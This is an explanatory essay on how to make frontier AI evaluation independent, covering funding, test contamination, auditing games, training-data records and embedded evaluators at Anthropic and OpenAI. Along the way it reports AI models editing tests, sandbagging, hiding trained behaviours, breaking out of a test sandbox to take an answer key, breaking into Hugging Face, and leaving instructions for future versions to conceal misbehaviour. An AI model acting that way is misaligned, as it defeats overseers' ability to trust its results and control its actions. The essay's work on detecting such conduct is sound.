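Delegation does not always fail. The FAA had delegated certification work for decades while flying became much safer, and Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than any official could. Delegation is most dangerous when the engineers know about a late change that the regulator does not, and their managers are worried about the schedule. In 2020 Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA more say over who does the work and set penalties for managers who interfere with it. An AI developer's internal evaluators are in a similar position to Boeing's engineers, except that they usually have no legal duty to anyone outside the company.

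### The Atomic Energy Commission after the split

A public body can have a conflict of interest even if nobody pays it for a verdict. From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote civilian nuclear power and regulate its safety. These duties conflicted because every costly safety requirement made it harder to get reactors built. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, giving regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to a different agency.

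In March 1979, four years after the new regulator opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated, chaired by John Kemeny, found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the regulator's practices. Congress had changed the legal mission, but the regulator had inherited its predecessor's regulatory staff and much of its way of working.

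The regulator became much stricter after the accident. The split may have made that easier, but it's hard to know without a comparable case in which the old commission was kept. Four years of formal separation before the accident had not been enough to change how the staff saw their job. Governments that want to both lead in AI and regulate it should probably not expect a new agency with the same people to behave differently right away.

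### Who should pay for AI evaluation?

Developers can pay evaluators quickly and generously. Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will place evaluators inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, though Anthropic says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* adds that the deal is not exclusive, so Accenture can work for other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators.

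This looks uncomfortably like the old system in Gujarat, because the party under inspection picks and pays the inspector. Accenture has a valuable reputation to protect, and Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can give auditors better incentives in a market with few firms. But they also think recent American history shows that reputation isn't enough without oversight. Arthur Andersen had a valuable reputation and still approved Enron's misleading accounts.

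On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter setting out minimum requirements for independence. According to The Straits Times, they wanted evaluators that are not owned or governed by AI companies, have no other significant business with them, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so whether it meets the second condition depends on how much of that work involves Anthropic. The third condition rules out a fee for a favourable verdict, but an evaluator that meets it could still worry about losing the next contract if its report is harsh.

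Philanthropic funding avoids that worry, at least in its direct form. METR, a US non-profit that tests advanced AI agents, announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, though the comparison is loose because donors may pay commitments over several years. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones. It also took no payment from OpenAI for investigating how the company's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR has been discussing a self-funded trial of some elements of embedded evaluation at Anthropic.

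But METR still depends on developers. It acknowledges that it uses a significant number of free tokens, the units companies use to meter and charge for the use of their models. More importantly, developers decide whether METR gets access to their internal models at all. METR needs a developer's invitation to enter its offices, whereas an auditor in Gujarat's new system could enter a factory because a third party had sent it there.

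Critics also point to personal ties. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026) notes that METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that several of its main funders have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put a lot of money into AI risk research. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from auditing Anthropic, that METR is too small, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

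I think the point about authority is the strongest of these, and no donor can fix that problem. The personal ties are a drawback, but they are hard to avoid entirely while most people who understand frontier models have worked at the companies that build them.

Relying on donors is also a form of dependence. *Funders*, a list published by Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, shows five grants totalling about $34.6 million from one philanthropic organisation, Coefficient Giving, between March 2025 and October 2026. A single grant accounted for $22.7 million of that. For a non-profit funded this way, a change in one donor's priorities is a bigger threat than an angry developer.

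### Pools and levies

A pooled fund weakens the link between any one developer and any one evaluator, but who runs the fund matters a lot. Suppose five developers each contribute $40 million a year, and each then chooses an evaluator for the fund to pay. Evaluators must still compete for the developers' favour, as auditors did in Gujarat before the experiment. If the fund assigns the evaluators instead, a developer that dislikes a report can still leave and withdraw its fifth of the budget.

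Under a compulsory levy, companies can't stop paying because they dislike a finding, though they can still lobby for a smaller budget. The US nuclear regulator recovers most of its budget through fees that nuclear companies must pay by law, and public companies pay a levy for the board that inspects auditors. Direct government funding has the same advantage, although governments that depend on AI companies or invest in them may have their own reasons to prefer favorable findings.

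The evidence from Gujarat supports funding evaluations through a levy or public money rather than direct payment by the developer, provided that an outside body also assigns the evaluators and someone re-tests their work. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves. Factories under the new system therefore lost their choice of auditor but also stopped paying for audits. AI developers would have to give up choosing their evaluators and still pay, so they might resist more. Some American lawmakers want government-licensed private verifiers, but licensing doesn't determine who pays, and Gujarat's auditors were already licensed before the new system.

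### What doesn't carry over from factories

The biggest difference from AI is that pollution has an agreed measure. The legal limit for boiler dust was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and an auditor and a back-checker could sample the same chimney with the same technology and expect similar numbers. AI risk has no such unit, so two competent evaluators can study the same model honestly and carefully and still disagree about whether it is dangerous.

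Gujarat's accuracy bonus would be hard to copy for AI evaluation. It rewarded auditors for matching readings that were probably close to the truth. If a fund paid AI evaluators for matching a second team's judgement of overall risk, it would reward agreement, even on mistakes both teams tend to make. An evaluator who noticed a danger everyone else had missed would lose the bonus.

Back-checks could still work for narrower claims. If a developer reports that a model edits the tests on 8% of programming tasks, a second team can run fresh tasks of the same kind on the same checkpoint and see whether the rate is also roughly 8%. That would catch invented results, the wrong checkpoint and selective reporting. It would not show whether 8% is too high, or whether someone should have been testing for something else.

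Randomly assigning auditors would also be harder in AI. Gujarat had hundreds of similar factories and, in the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms. There are only a few leading AI developers, and an evaluator may need months to understand how one of them works. For complicated clients, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. That would suit AI better, but it would also give auditors and clients more time to become friends.

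There may not be enough evaluators to assign, either. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, and Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that it has struggled to hire enough researchers despite its fundraising. Money from a levy would help evaluators compete with developers' salaries, but training people would take time.

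Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's electricity, yet about 30% of factories under each audit system filed no audit report. Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty factories under the old system were avoiding the audits. Opting out would be even easier under a voluntary scheme for AI. And an honest report on an AI model may change very little if the developer can release the model anyway.

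## Who controls the training data, and what can others learn without it?

An AI developer can change a test's results, sometimes by accident, because a model's answers depend on its training data. Even an evaluator with complete technical, managerial and financial independence will report a misleading score if the developer has already trained the model on the test questions. A factory in Gujarat had less control over its audit, since it could put pressure on the auditor but could not change what an instrument in its chimney recorded.

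### What this control covers

Most of the data is text for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict what comes next in web pages, books and computer code. Developers collect this text with web crawlers, license it from publishers and sometimes reuse their customers' conversations. They then add feedback, which consists of example answers and ratings from paid workers or other AI models. They also give the model tasks to practise on, each with a reward signal, such as the automatic tests in the earlier programming example. Finally, there are the records of which data went into which checkpoint, what the filters removed and who made each change.

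The developer's staff can in principle look at all of this, but outsiders see very little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. Companies scored lowest on basic properties of their data, such as its size, languages and subject matter, where the average was 15% and eight of the 13 scored zero.

| Part of the data | What outsiders could see in the 2025 index |
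| --- | --- |
| Pretraining text | Five companies gave its size; only IBM named its licensed sources |
| Human and synthetic feedback | Three companies scored above 50% on how they acquire data, which includes this material |
| Training tasks and reward signals | No question asked for these directly; about half the companies described their training stages and objectives |
| Records | No company disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions |

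Evaluators embedded in a company may see more than outsiders can, depending on the terms of their access. California and the European Union require developers to publish summaries of their training data. But Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that accountability also requires knowing the practices and reasoning behind a dataset.

The UK's data protection regulator supervised leading developers for two years and found that many did not sufficiently understand whether their training data contained personal information, according to National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model*.

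### When test questions leak into training

Test contamination happens when the questions in a test set, often with their answers, enter the training data.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for leaked questions from benchmarks (published test sets for comparing models) in four public base models, which have had little training beyond pretraining. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one benchmark question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Sometimes the model wrote out other questions from the same benchmark. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it and the official answer, and neither had appeared in the model's input.

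ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test. In one case it copied a spelling mistake from the original. DeepSeek's comparable model reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

The researchers then marked every answer to a leaked question as wrong and recalculated the scores. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four models. DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points. ERNIE's true inflation could be above or below 16.6 points, because it could presumably have solved some of the leaked questions anyway, while the adjustment misses questions that a model has memorized well enough to answer but not to recite.

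Controlled experiments show cause and effect more clearly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models from scratch and mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of a 5,000-question maths test into their training text. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored close to the uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to near the maximum. When the researchers reworded the questions or changed the numbers, scores fell to roughly zero, so the models had memorised the solutions without learning the maths. The largest model had only 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and none could do the maths without the leak, so a stronger model would have less to gain from one.

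*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured the gain from leaked benchmarks in a more capable model, with about 7 billion parameters. The model averaged 53.3% after training on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of six benchmarks, compared with 42.5% after training on 15,000 ordinary examples and 61.2% after training on 1.2 million. The leak therefore produced more than half of the improvement that came from using 80 times as much ordinary data.

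Test material can end up in training data without anyone cheating. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from public code repositories that many developers also use for training. OpenAI reports in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it used one of its models to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three could reproduce the official fix or specific details of the wording for some of the tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that other developers do the same.

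A leak can make a model look more or less dangerous, depending on the test. If questions about hacking leak, the model looks more capable than it is, and the developer may be too cautious. A leak of the programming tasks in the earlier example would hide the test-editing and make the model look safer than it is. A developer under pressure to release has much less reason to look for that kind of leak.

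### What outsiders can detect by themselves

Researchers found the leaks in ERNIE and SWE-bench Verified by questioning the models, without examining the training data. They can sometimes find traces of hidden grading rules the same way. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes Schaeffer and Räuker's audit of Kimi K3.1, a Chinese model, on tasks with hidden grading tests. In 23% of its attempts, the model stated rules that existed only in those tests, while its predecessor never did. When the auditors edited a task to contradict one of the rules, the model still followed the old rule.

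A smaller replication found possible hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 1 of 63 for the older model. On a task that asked for four-part harmony in the style of Bach, K3.1 Pro listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checked. Ranges for choral voices are fairly standard, so it might have guessed them. The difference between the two models' counts is better evidence than any single example.

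Outsiders can also change a familiar test and see whether the score drops. On 89 programming tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 84% of the originals but 68% of the modified versions. A drop like this is more ambiguous evidence, because the modified tasks may simply be harder, or the developer may have trained on similar tasks without using the test itself.

These methods can show that a leak occurred but can't rule one out. That requires searching the training data, and *Test of Time* (2025) notes that most leading developers don't release theirs, even when they publish the model. Searching for exact copies isn't enough. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrased questions, fragments of solutions and online discussions may remain after a developer has deleted the originals.

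### When tests don't trigger the behaviour

Someone who controls the training data can also defeat an evaluation without knowing its questions. Suppose they train a model to write secure code except when the customer is a particular company. An evaluator runs 500 programming tasks, none of which mentions that company, and finds no problem. More tasks of the same kind wouldn't reveal the flaw. But someone searching the training data might notice that the company's name appears thousands of times, always next to faulty code.

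Researchers study this problem with auditing games, in which one team trains a flaw into a model and another team tries to find it. An influential example comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes it as an Anthropic exercise in which the investigating team had to identify a model's hidden objective, a goal trained into it that its ordinary behaviour does not reveal. The investigators did not know what the objective was, but they knew that the model had one, which made their task easier than a real evaluation, where there may be nothing to find.

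*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute and its collaborators. Auditors examined five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests. The auditors didn't know how the models had been trained, and they classified only one of the five correctly. When they could also train the models themselves, which requires much deeper access than asking questions, they got two right. Five models and one team of auditors are too few to give a reliable success rate, but the results show that capable people with access to a model's internals can still get the wrong answer.

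In 2026, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues ran a larger experiment, *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country, and then trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone. The best additional tool, which used a second AI model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity did worse, and one reduced the success rate to 22.3%. None of the tools showed the investigator the training data. So access to a model's parameters does not by itself reveal what someone trained into it.

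The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs when the researchers had trained a behaviour using documents that described it. The tool helped much less when they had used example conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, and its advantage largely disappeared when they also used the more effective of their two methods for preventing confessions. Whoever controls the training therefore has some control over how difficult the audit will be.

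### How much does seeing the data help?

Egler and colleagues tested what an auditor can learn without the training data, in a setting where customers upload their own data to customise a developer's model. They used eight customised models that had become harmful and five that had not. An AI auditor gave each model a risk score, sometimes with access to the customer's data and sometimes without it. The researchers repeated every audit 20 times.

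The table's middle column shows how many audits of harmful models raised an alarm when the threshold allowed false alarms on about 1% of harmless models. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen harmful model received a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.50.

| What the auditor could use | Harmful models detected | Chance of ranking the harmful model higher |
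| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions to the model, before and after customising | 1.4% | 0.56 |
| Training data only | 23.1% | 0.85 |
| Training data and questions | 20.3% | 0.79 |
| Training data, questions, and safety tests adapted to the data | 47.7% | 0.87 |
| All tools | 56.2% | 0.81 |

An auditor who could only ask questions did barely better than chance. Access to the training data alone helped a great deal, and it helped most when the auditor used the data to design new safety tests. Letting the auditor ask questions as well brought no further improvement.

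The last column is more reliable. The false-alarm threshold is based on only 100 audits of harmless models, so one or two unusual scores can change the middle column a lot. For example, removing one tool from the full set cut detection from 56.2% to 4.2%, while the ranking score stayed at 0.81.

These datasets were also tiny compared with pretraining text, which no auditor could read in full. In some of them, no single example was suspicious, and one consisted of innocent-looking output from a harmful model. Knowing where that output came from would probably have been more useful than reading it, so an auditor needs records of the data's origin as well as the data itself.

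### FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over who may see a test concerns FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult maths problems that the non-profit Epoch AI created and announced in November 2024. OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark, had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them, but many of the mathematicians who wrote them did not know that an AI company was involved. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's role, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3, a model that OpenAI had tested on the benchmark.

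After contributors complained, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms. OpenAI had the questions and solutions for all but 50 of the 300 problems. Epoch AI was still finalising those 50 as a held-out set, for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Epoch AI could test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

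In a statement quoted in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI adds that OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally, and that OpenAI supported the held-out set. Neither account offers evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. But the promise was the main protection for the other 250 problems, and outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept it.

The held-out set was a sensible response, though a fairly weak detector. Suppose a model solves 25% of the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI has. If the two sets are equally difficult and nothing has leaked, its score on the other 50 should also be about 25%. Chance alone gives the gap between the two scores a standard error of

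√(0.25 × 0.75 / 250 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 50) ≈ 0.067

or 6.7 percentage points. A gap would need to reach about 13 points, or two standard errors, before it was good evidence of a leak. A leak that raised the score by 5 points would usually go unnoticed. OpenAI could also, in principle, have paid mathematicians to solve the 50 questions.

### A separate custodian for test sets

A stronger arrangement is for an outside custodian to hold the test questions and answers, run the tests and tell the developer only the scores. The custodian could be a government institute, a university or a non-profit, as long as the developer neither owns the tests nor decides who else may use them.

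Test questions are harder to keep secret once testing starts. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer receives every question the custodian sends. A contract can forbid the developer to keep the questions, but the custodian has to trust it to comply. Running the model on a neutral computer avoids this problem but creates a security risk for the developer, whose model is very valuable. The custodian can also use each set of questions only once, which is the safest option for behaviour tests but the most expensive. The answers also need to be protected from the model. According to The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026), Kimi K3 got online during a cybersecurity test and downloaded the answer key from a public website.

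Keeping a test secret means fewer people can find mistakes in it. OpenAI re-examined 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models could not reliably solve and found serious flaws in 59% of them, although three experts had checked each problem before publication. A custodian could reduce the risk of missed mistakes by publishing retired questions and letting outside experts inspect current ones under confidentiality agreements.

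### Sealed records of the training data

A developer can use a hash to commit itself to a record of its data without showing the data. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. The same file always produces the same hash, even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different one, and it is practically impossible to construct another file with the same hash. If each entry in the record includes the hash of the previous entry, the hashes form a chain, and nobody can alter an early entry without changing every later one.

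The developer would deposit the latest hash with an outside body before each evaluation. If an investigator later got access to the data, perhaps after an accident, they could recompute the hashes to check whether anyone had changed the files. Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026), in *ContextNest*, built a system like this for the documents that AI agents consult at work. Each entry covers a document's content, author, time and position in the sequence. The system detects tampering but doesn't prevent it, and they leave training data to future work.

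Hashes can also help a custodian look for leaked questions. The developer could hash every run of, say, 13 words in its training text, and the custodian could do the same for the test. A neutral party would then compare the two lists, so neither side would have to reveal its text to the other. This would miss paraphrased questions, because they would produce different hashes. The lists would also need protection, because anyone who held one could check whether a sentence, such as a line from a private letter, was in the data.

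The bigger weakness of a chain of hashes is that the developer can leave data out of it, since the chain proves only that nobody changed the data that was recorded. An auditor could look for omissions by comparing the record with the computing bill. If the recorded data would have taken 10 days of computing and the company paid for 14, the company should explain the other four. The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as a failed run, so it doesn't prove that data was left out. The developer must also keep the data, because a hash is of little use once the file is gone.

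### A second person for data changes

The simplest split is a maker-checker rule for data, under which whoever makes a change cannot approve it. An engineer who wants to add a batch of programming tasks would have to explain where they came from and what the model gets rewarded for, and a colleague would examine them before training began. Sulpovar and colleagues similarly distinguish editors from reviewers in their document system.

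In the earlier example, such a reviewer might have noticed that the model could pass some tasks by editing the tests. If 2% of the tasks had this flaw, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them 64% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), and a sample of 150 would include one 95% of the time, though the reviewer would still have to recognise the flaw. Sampling is nearly useless against a saboteur who hides ten bad examples among a million good ones, so the reviewer also needs software that searches the whole batch.

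Exempting small datasets from two-person approval would be a mistake, even though banks often let one person approve small payments. Egler and colleagues cite research in which training on ten examples undid a model's safeguards. A better exemption might cover routine changes, such as removing duplicates, with a second person checking some of them afterwards.

The rule takes little effort and requires no disclosure to outsiders, so there is little excuse for not having it. Like any check between colleagues who share a manager, it should work better against honest mistakes than against motivated judgement or abuse. The evidence for it comes mostly from experience with money and software, because there has been no equivalent of the Gujarat experiment for training data.

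### Privacy, trade secrets and security

Developers have some good reasons not to let outsiders browse their data. For example, it may contain conversations from customers who never agreed to let an auditor read them. Instead, the auditor could run searches on the developer's computers and take away only the results, or read a sample with names removed. Privacy can also conflict with record-keeping. If a person has the right to have their data deleted, the developer can delete the file and keep its hash with a note of the reason, but investigators can then no longer check what the file said.

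Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle for training tasks and reward signals, which competitors could copy. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that an evaluator who works for several developers might unintentionally carry know-how between them. Confidentiality agreements and limits on which staff may work for a rival can reduce this risk.

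But the need for secrecy is easy to exaggerate. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, IBM received full marks on all 34 questions about how it built its model, including those on data, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each received three or fewer. IBM is not competing to build the most capable model, so it may have less to lose from disclosure. The index also mentions copyright lawsuits as a reason for companies to say little about their data, but avoiding lawsuits is not a good reason to deny a safety auditor access.

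Outside access also gives thieves more people to target, and a custodian holding every leading developer's test sets or data records would be especially attractive to them. Charnock and colleagues suggest secure reading rooms, temporary accounts, logs of everything an evaluator opens, and access only to what each person's task requires. They think developers can probably manage the risks this way, although it would take staff time. Cryptographic methods might eventually let a developer prove facts about its data without revealing the data, but they are still too slow and cumbersome to use reliably at this scale.

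## Who evaluates the model, and on whose terms?

Most testing of advanced AI happens inside the company that built it. The developer's staff have the checkpoints, the computing power and months of experience with the model, so they can run tests that outsiders can't. They also decide which results to share.

### Publishing the best result

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) shows how much the choice of which results to publish can matter. It examines Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models. Visitors to the site type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. The study found that a few large companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the rating they liked best. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

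Publishing only the highest rating among several versions of a model inflates that rating, even if the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, and the ratings came out 17 points apart. If chance shifts each rating with a standard deviation of 10 points, a single version's rating will be correct on average, but the highest rating among five identical versions will average about 12 points too high, and among 27 about 20 points.

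The leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the paper, and votes cast after a release gradually correct a lucky rating. But the numbers in a developer's own safety report usually aren't corrected, because nobody else can repeat the tests on the same checkpoint with the same settings.

A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to prefer low scores on tests for dangerous abilities, and can easily get them without cheating. Suppose a model breaks into a practice computer on 10% of attempts. If attempts are independent, it succeeds at least once in five attempts 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). The developer could accurately report either figure, but 41% is closer to what a patient attacker would experience. A tester can also keep the score low by giving the model poor tools, or by not looking for better instructions once the score seems safe.

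Testers would lose much of this freedom if they reported how many versions, attempts and settings they tried. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), proposes reporting principles for both developers and outside evaluators, because their different interests lead them to disclose different things. But readers would still have to trust the developer's count of its own test runs unless someone else had seen the logs.

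### What the finished model doesn't show

Outside testing has mostly happened late in a model's development. According to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported independent tests of early checkpoints before release since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 these covered areas such as deception and offensive hacking. Such testing can find a lot, but it doesn't show what happened during training or what the company does with a model before releasing it.

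Suppose that halfway through training, the model in the earlier example edits the tests on 8% of tasks. The engineers could remove the faulty tasks and retrain from an earlier checkpoint, or they could keep the faulty tasks and add a few thousand examples of the model behaving well. Either repair might lower the rate to 1% by the final checkpoint. After the second repair, though, the model may have learned to behave well only on tasks that resemble the added examples, and an evaluator who sees only the final rate can't tell which repair the engineers made.

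Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) makes the fullest argument for examining models before training ends. Apollo, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, is mainly worried about scheming, in which an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend while hiding its intentions or abilities from them. Apollo argues that a scheming model escapes detection only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and its reasoning is so hard to understand that investigators can't work out what it would do in other situations. A model partway through training may not yet meet both conditions, so investigators could find a goal in an early checkpoint that the final model would conceal.

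Apollo thinks scheming is probably easier to detect during training, but it is very uncertain. It concedes that scheming might also develop in a form that nobody can detect at any stage, in which case looking earlier wouldn't help. It also plans to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in developers commissioning them. Still, worrying behaviour has shown up during training in at least one case. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during its training for future versions of itself to hide errors and misbehaviour from users. Outsiders know about this because OpenAI chose to publish it.

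Late tests also become less informative as models get better at recognising them. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that a model capable of deception could behave safely when it noticed a test and differently once in use. Evaluators with deeper access can check whether the model's reasoning mentions being tested, or look at how it behaves in ordinary work.

The other blind spot is internal use. In January 2025, METR published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running inside OpenAI. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that many safety researchers, including Apollo's, believe permanent outside observers could have prevented the break-in. That is possible, but OpenAI's own engineers saw the traffic in May and missed its significance, and outside observers might have too.

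Testing can also come too early. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a method that reliably gets past a model's safeguards. OpenAI said it fixed the problem before release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final safeguards, and concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word that the problem was fixed.

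Developers are reluctant to give outsiders more time at that stage because every extra day of testing can delay the release. Apollo points out that assessments of the training run avoid this problem, since evaluators can work while training continues.

### How deep can an evaluator look?

Apollo sorts these assessments by what the evaluator examines. In a checkpoint evaluation, the evaluator tests checkpoints without seeing the training data. The developer can run the tests itself and send back the transcripts, or let the evaluator question the checkpoints directly. Apollo prefers direct access because it lets the evaluator follow up on a strange answer.

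In a data inspection, the evaluator looks at the example answers, the practice tasks, the reward signals and the model's attempts at the tasks. Unlike checkpoint tests, this can show whether a model that deceives its testers in an artificial scenario also behaved deceptively during training and was rewarded for it, which would be much more worrying than the test result alone. The evaluator can also see whether the behaviour came from one faulty dataset, which is fairly easy to fix, or from weak incentives spread over hundreds of kinds of task.

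A process review covers the developer's decisions. The developer records what its staff noticed during training and what they changed in response, such as replacing a faulty set of tasks. In the test-editing example, a reviewer could tell from this record which of the two repairs the engineers had made. Apollo is concerned that many reasonable repairs can together train the model to look good. If engineers repeatedly respond to alarming reasoning with examples of nicer reasoning, they may teach the model to hide its reasoning. Nobody yet knows how often engineers can do this before it has that effect.

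Process reviews should expose fairly few trade secrets, since the developer can black out parts of the record. Data inspections expose more. Apollo distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as millions of training examples, from information that fits in a sentence, such as the design of an algorithm. A developer can protect the first kind by keeping the evaluator's work on its own computers and limiting how much data can leave. It mostly has to rely on confidentiality agreements for the second kind, because evaluators can remember what they read. Apollo suggests starting with old training runs, or with only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently.

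### From visits to desks

Outsiders had begun to get this kind of access before anyone publicly promised it. In February and March 2026, four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning they write out before answering). The resulting report, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), assessed companies instead of individual releases, so a developer could not avoid scrutiny by keeping its best model unreleased. But METR needed the companies' approval to disclose non-public information.

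METR also sent a staff member to test Anthropic's internal monitoring for three weeks and published an account in March. In a similar pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and the devices it lent them never left the building.

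They found several new vulnerabilities, which OpenAI says it has since fixed in its production safeguards, though neither non-profit has verified this.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. These terms were less open than those of some earlier evaluations, and both organisations said they expected more openness in future. The terms were adequate for improving OpenAI's security, since engineers can fix a flaw without the public knowing about it, but much less useful to outsiders who wanted to know how good that security was.

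On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to slow the pace at which AI models improve. The first step of his plan is embedded evaluators, who would have access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching public pledge the same day.

### What Anthropic has put in place

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have desks at the company, use its computers, and have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged documents and the architecture of the models.

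Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* attributes the last exception to Anthropic's fear of leaks, since evaluators may also work for its competitors. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architecture details when a question requires them. The six evaluators work separately from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see their work.

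Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories the two agreed on beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. The two seem to have bargained over these terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites a Reuters report from earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

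METR's place is the highest of three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest (SecureBio) | A narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Middle | More internal information | No approval needed; the evaluator can publicly challenge redactions |
| Highest (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the middle tier |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterwards. It is also holding early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

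Accenture, the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named, has run a joint business group with the company since the two announced a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. That makes it hard to see how Accenture could meet the condition on other business in the researchers' open letter.

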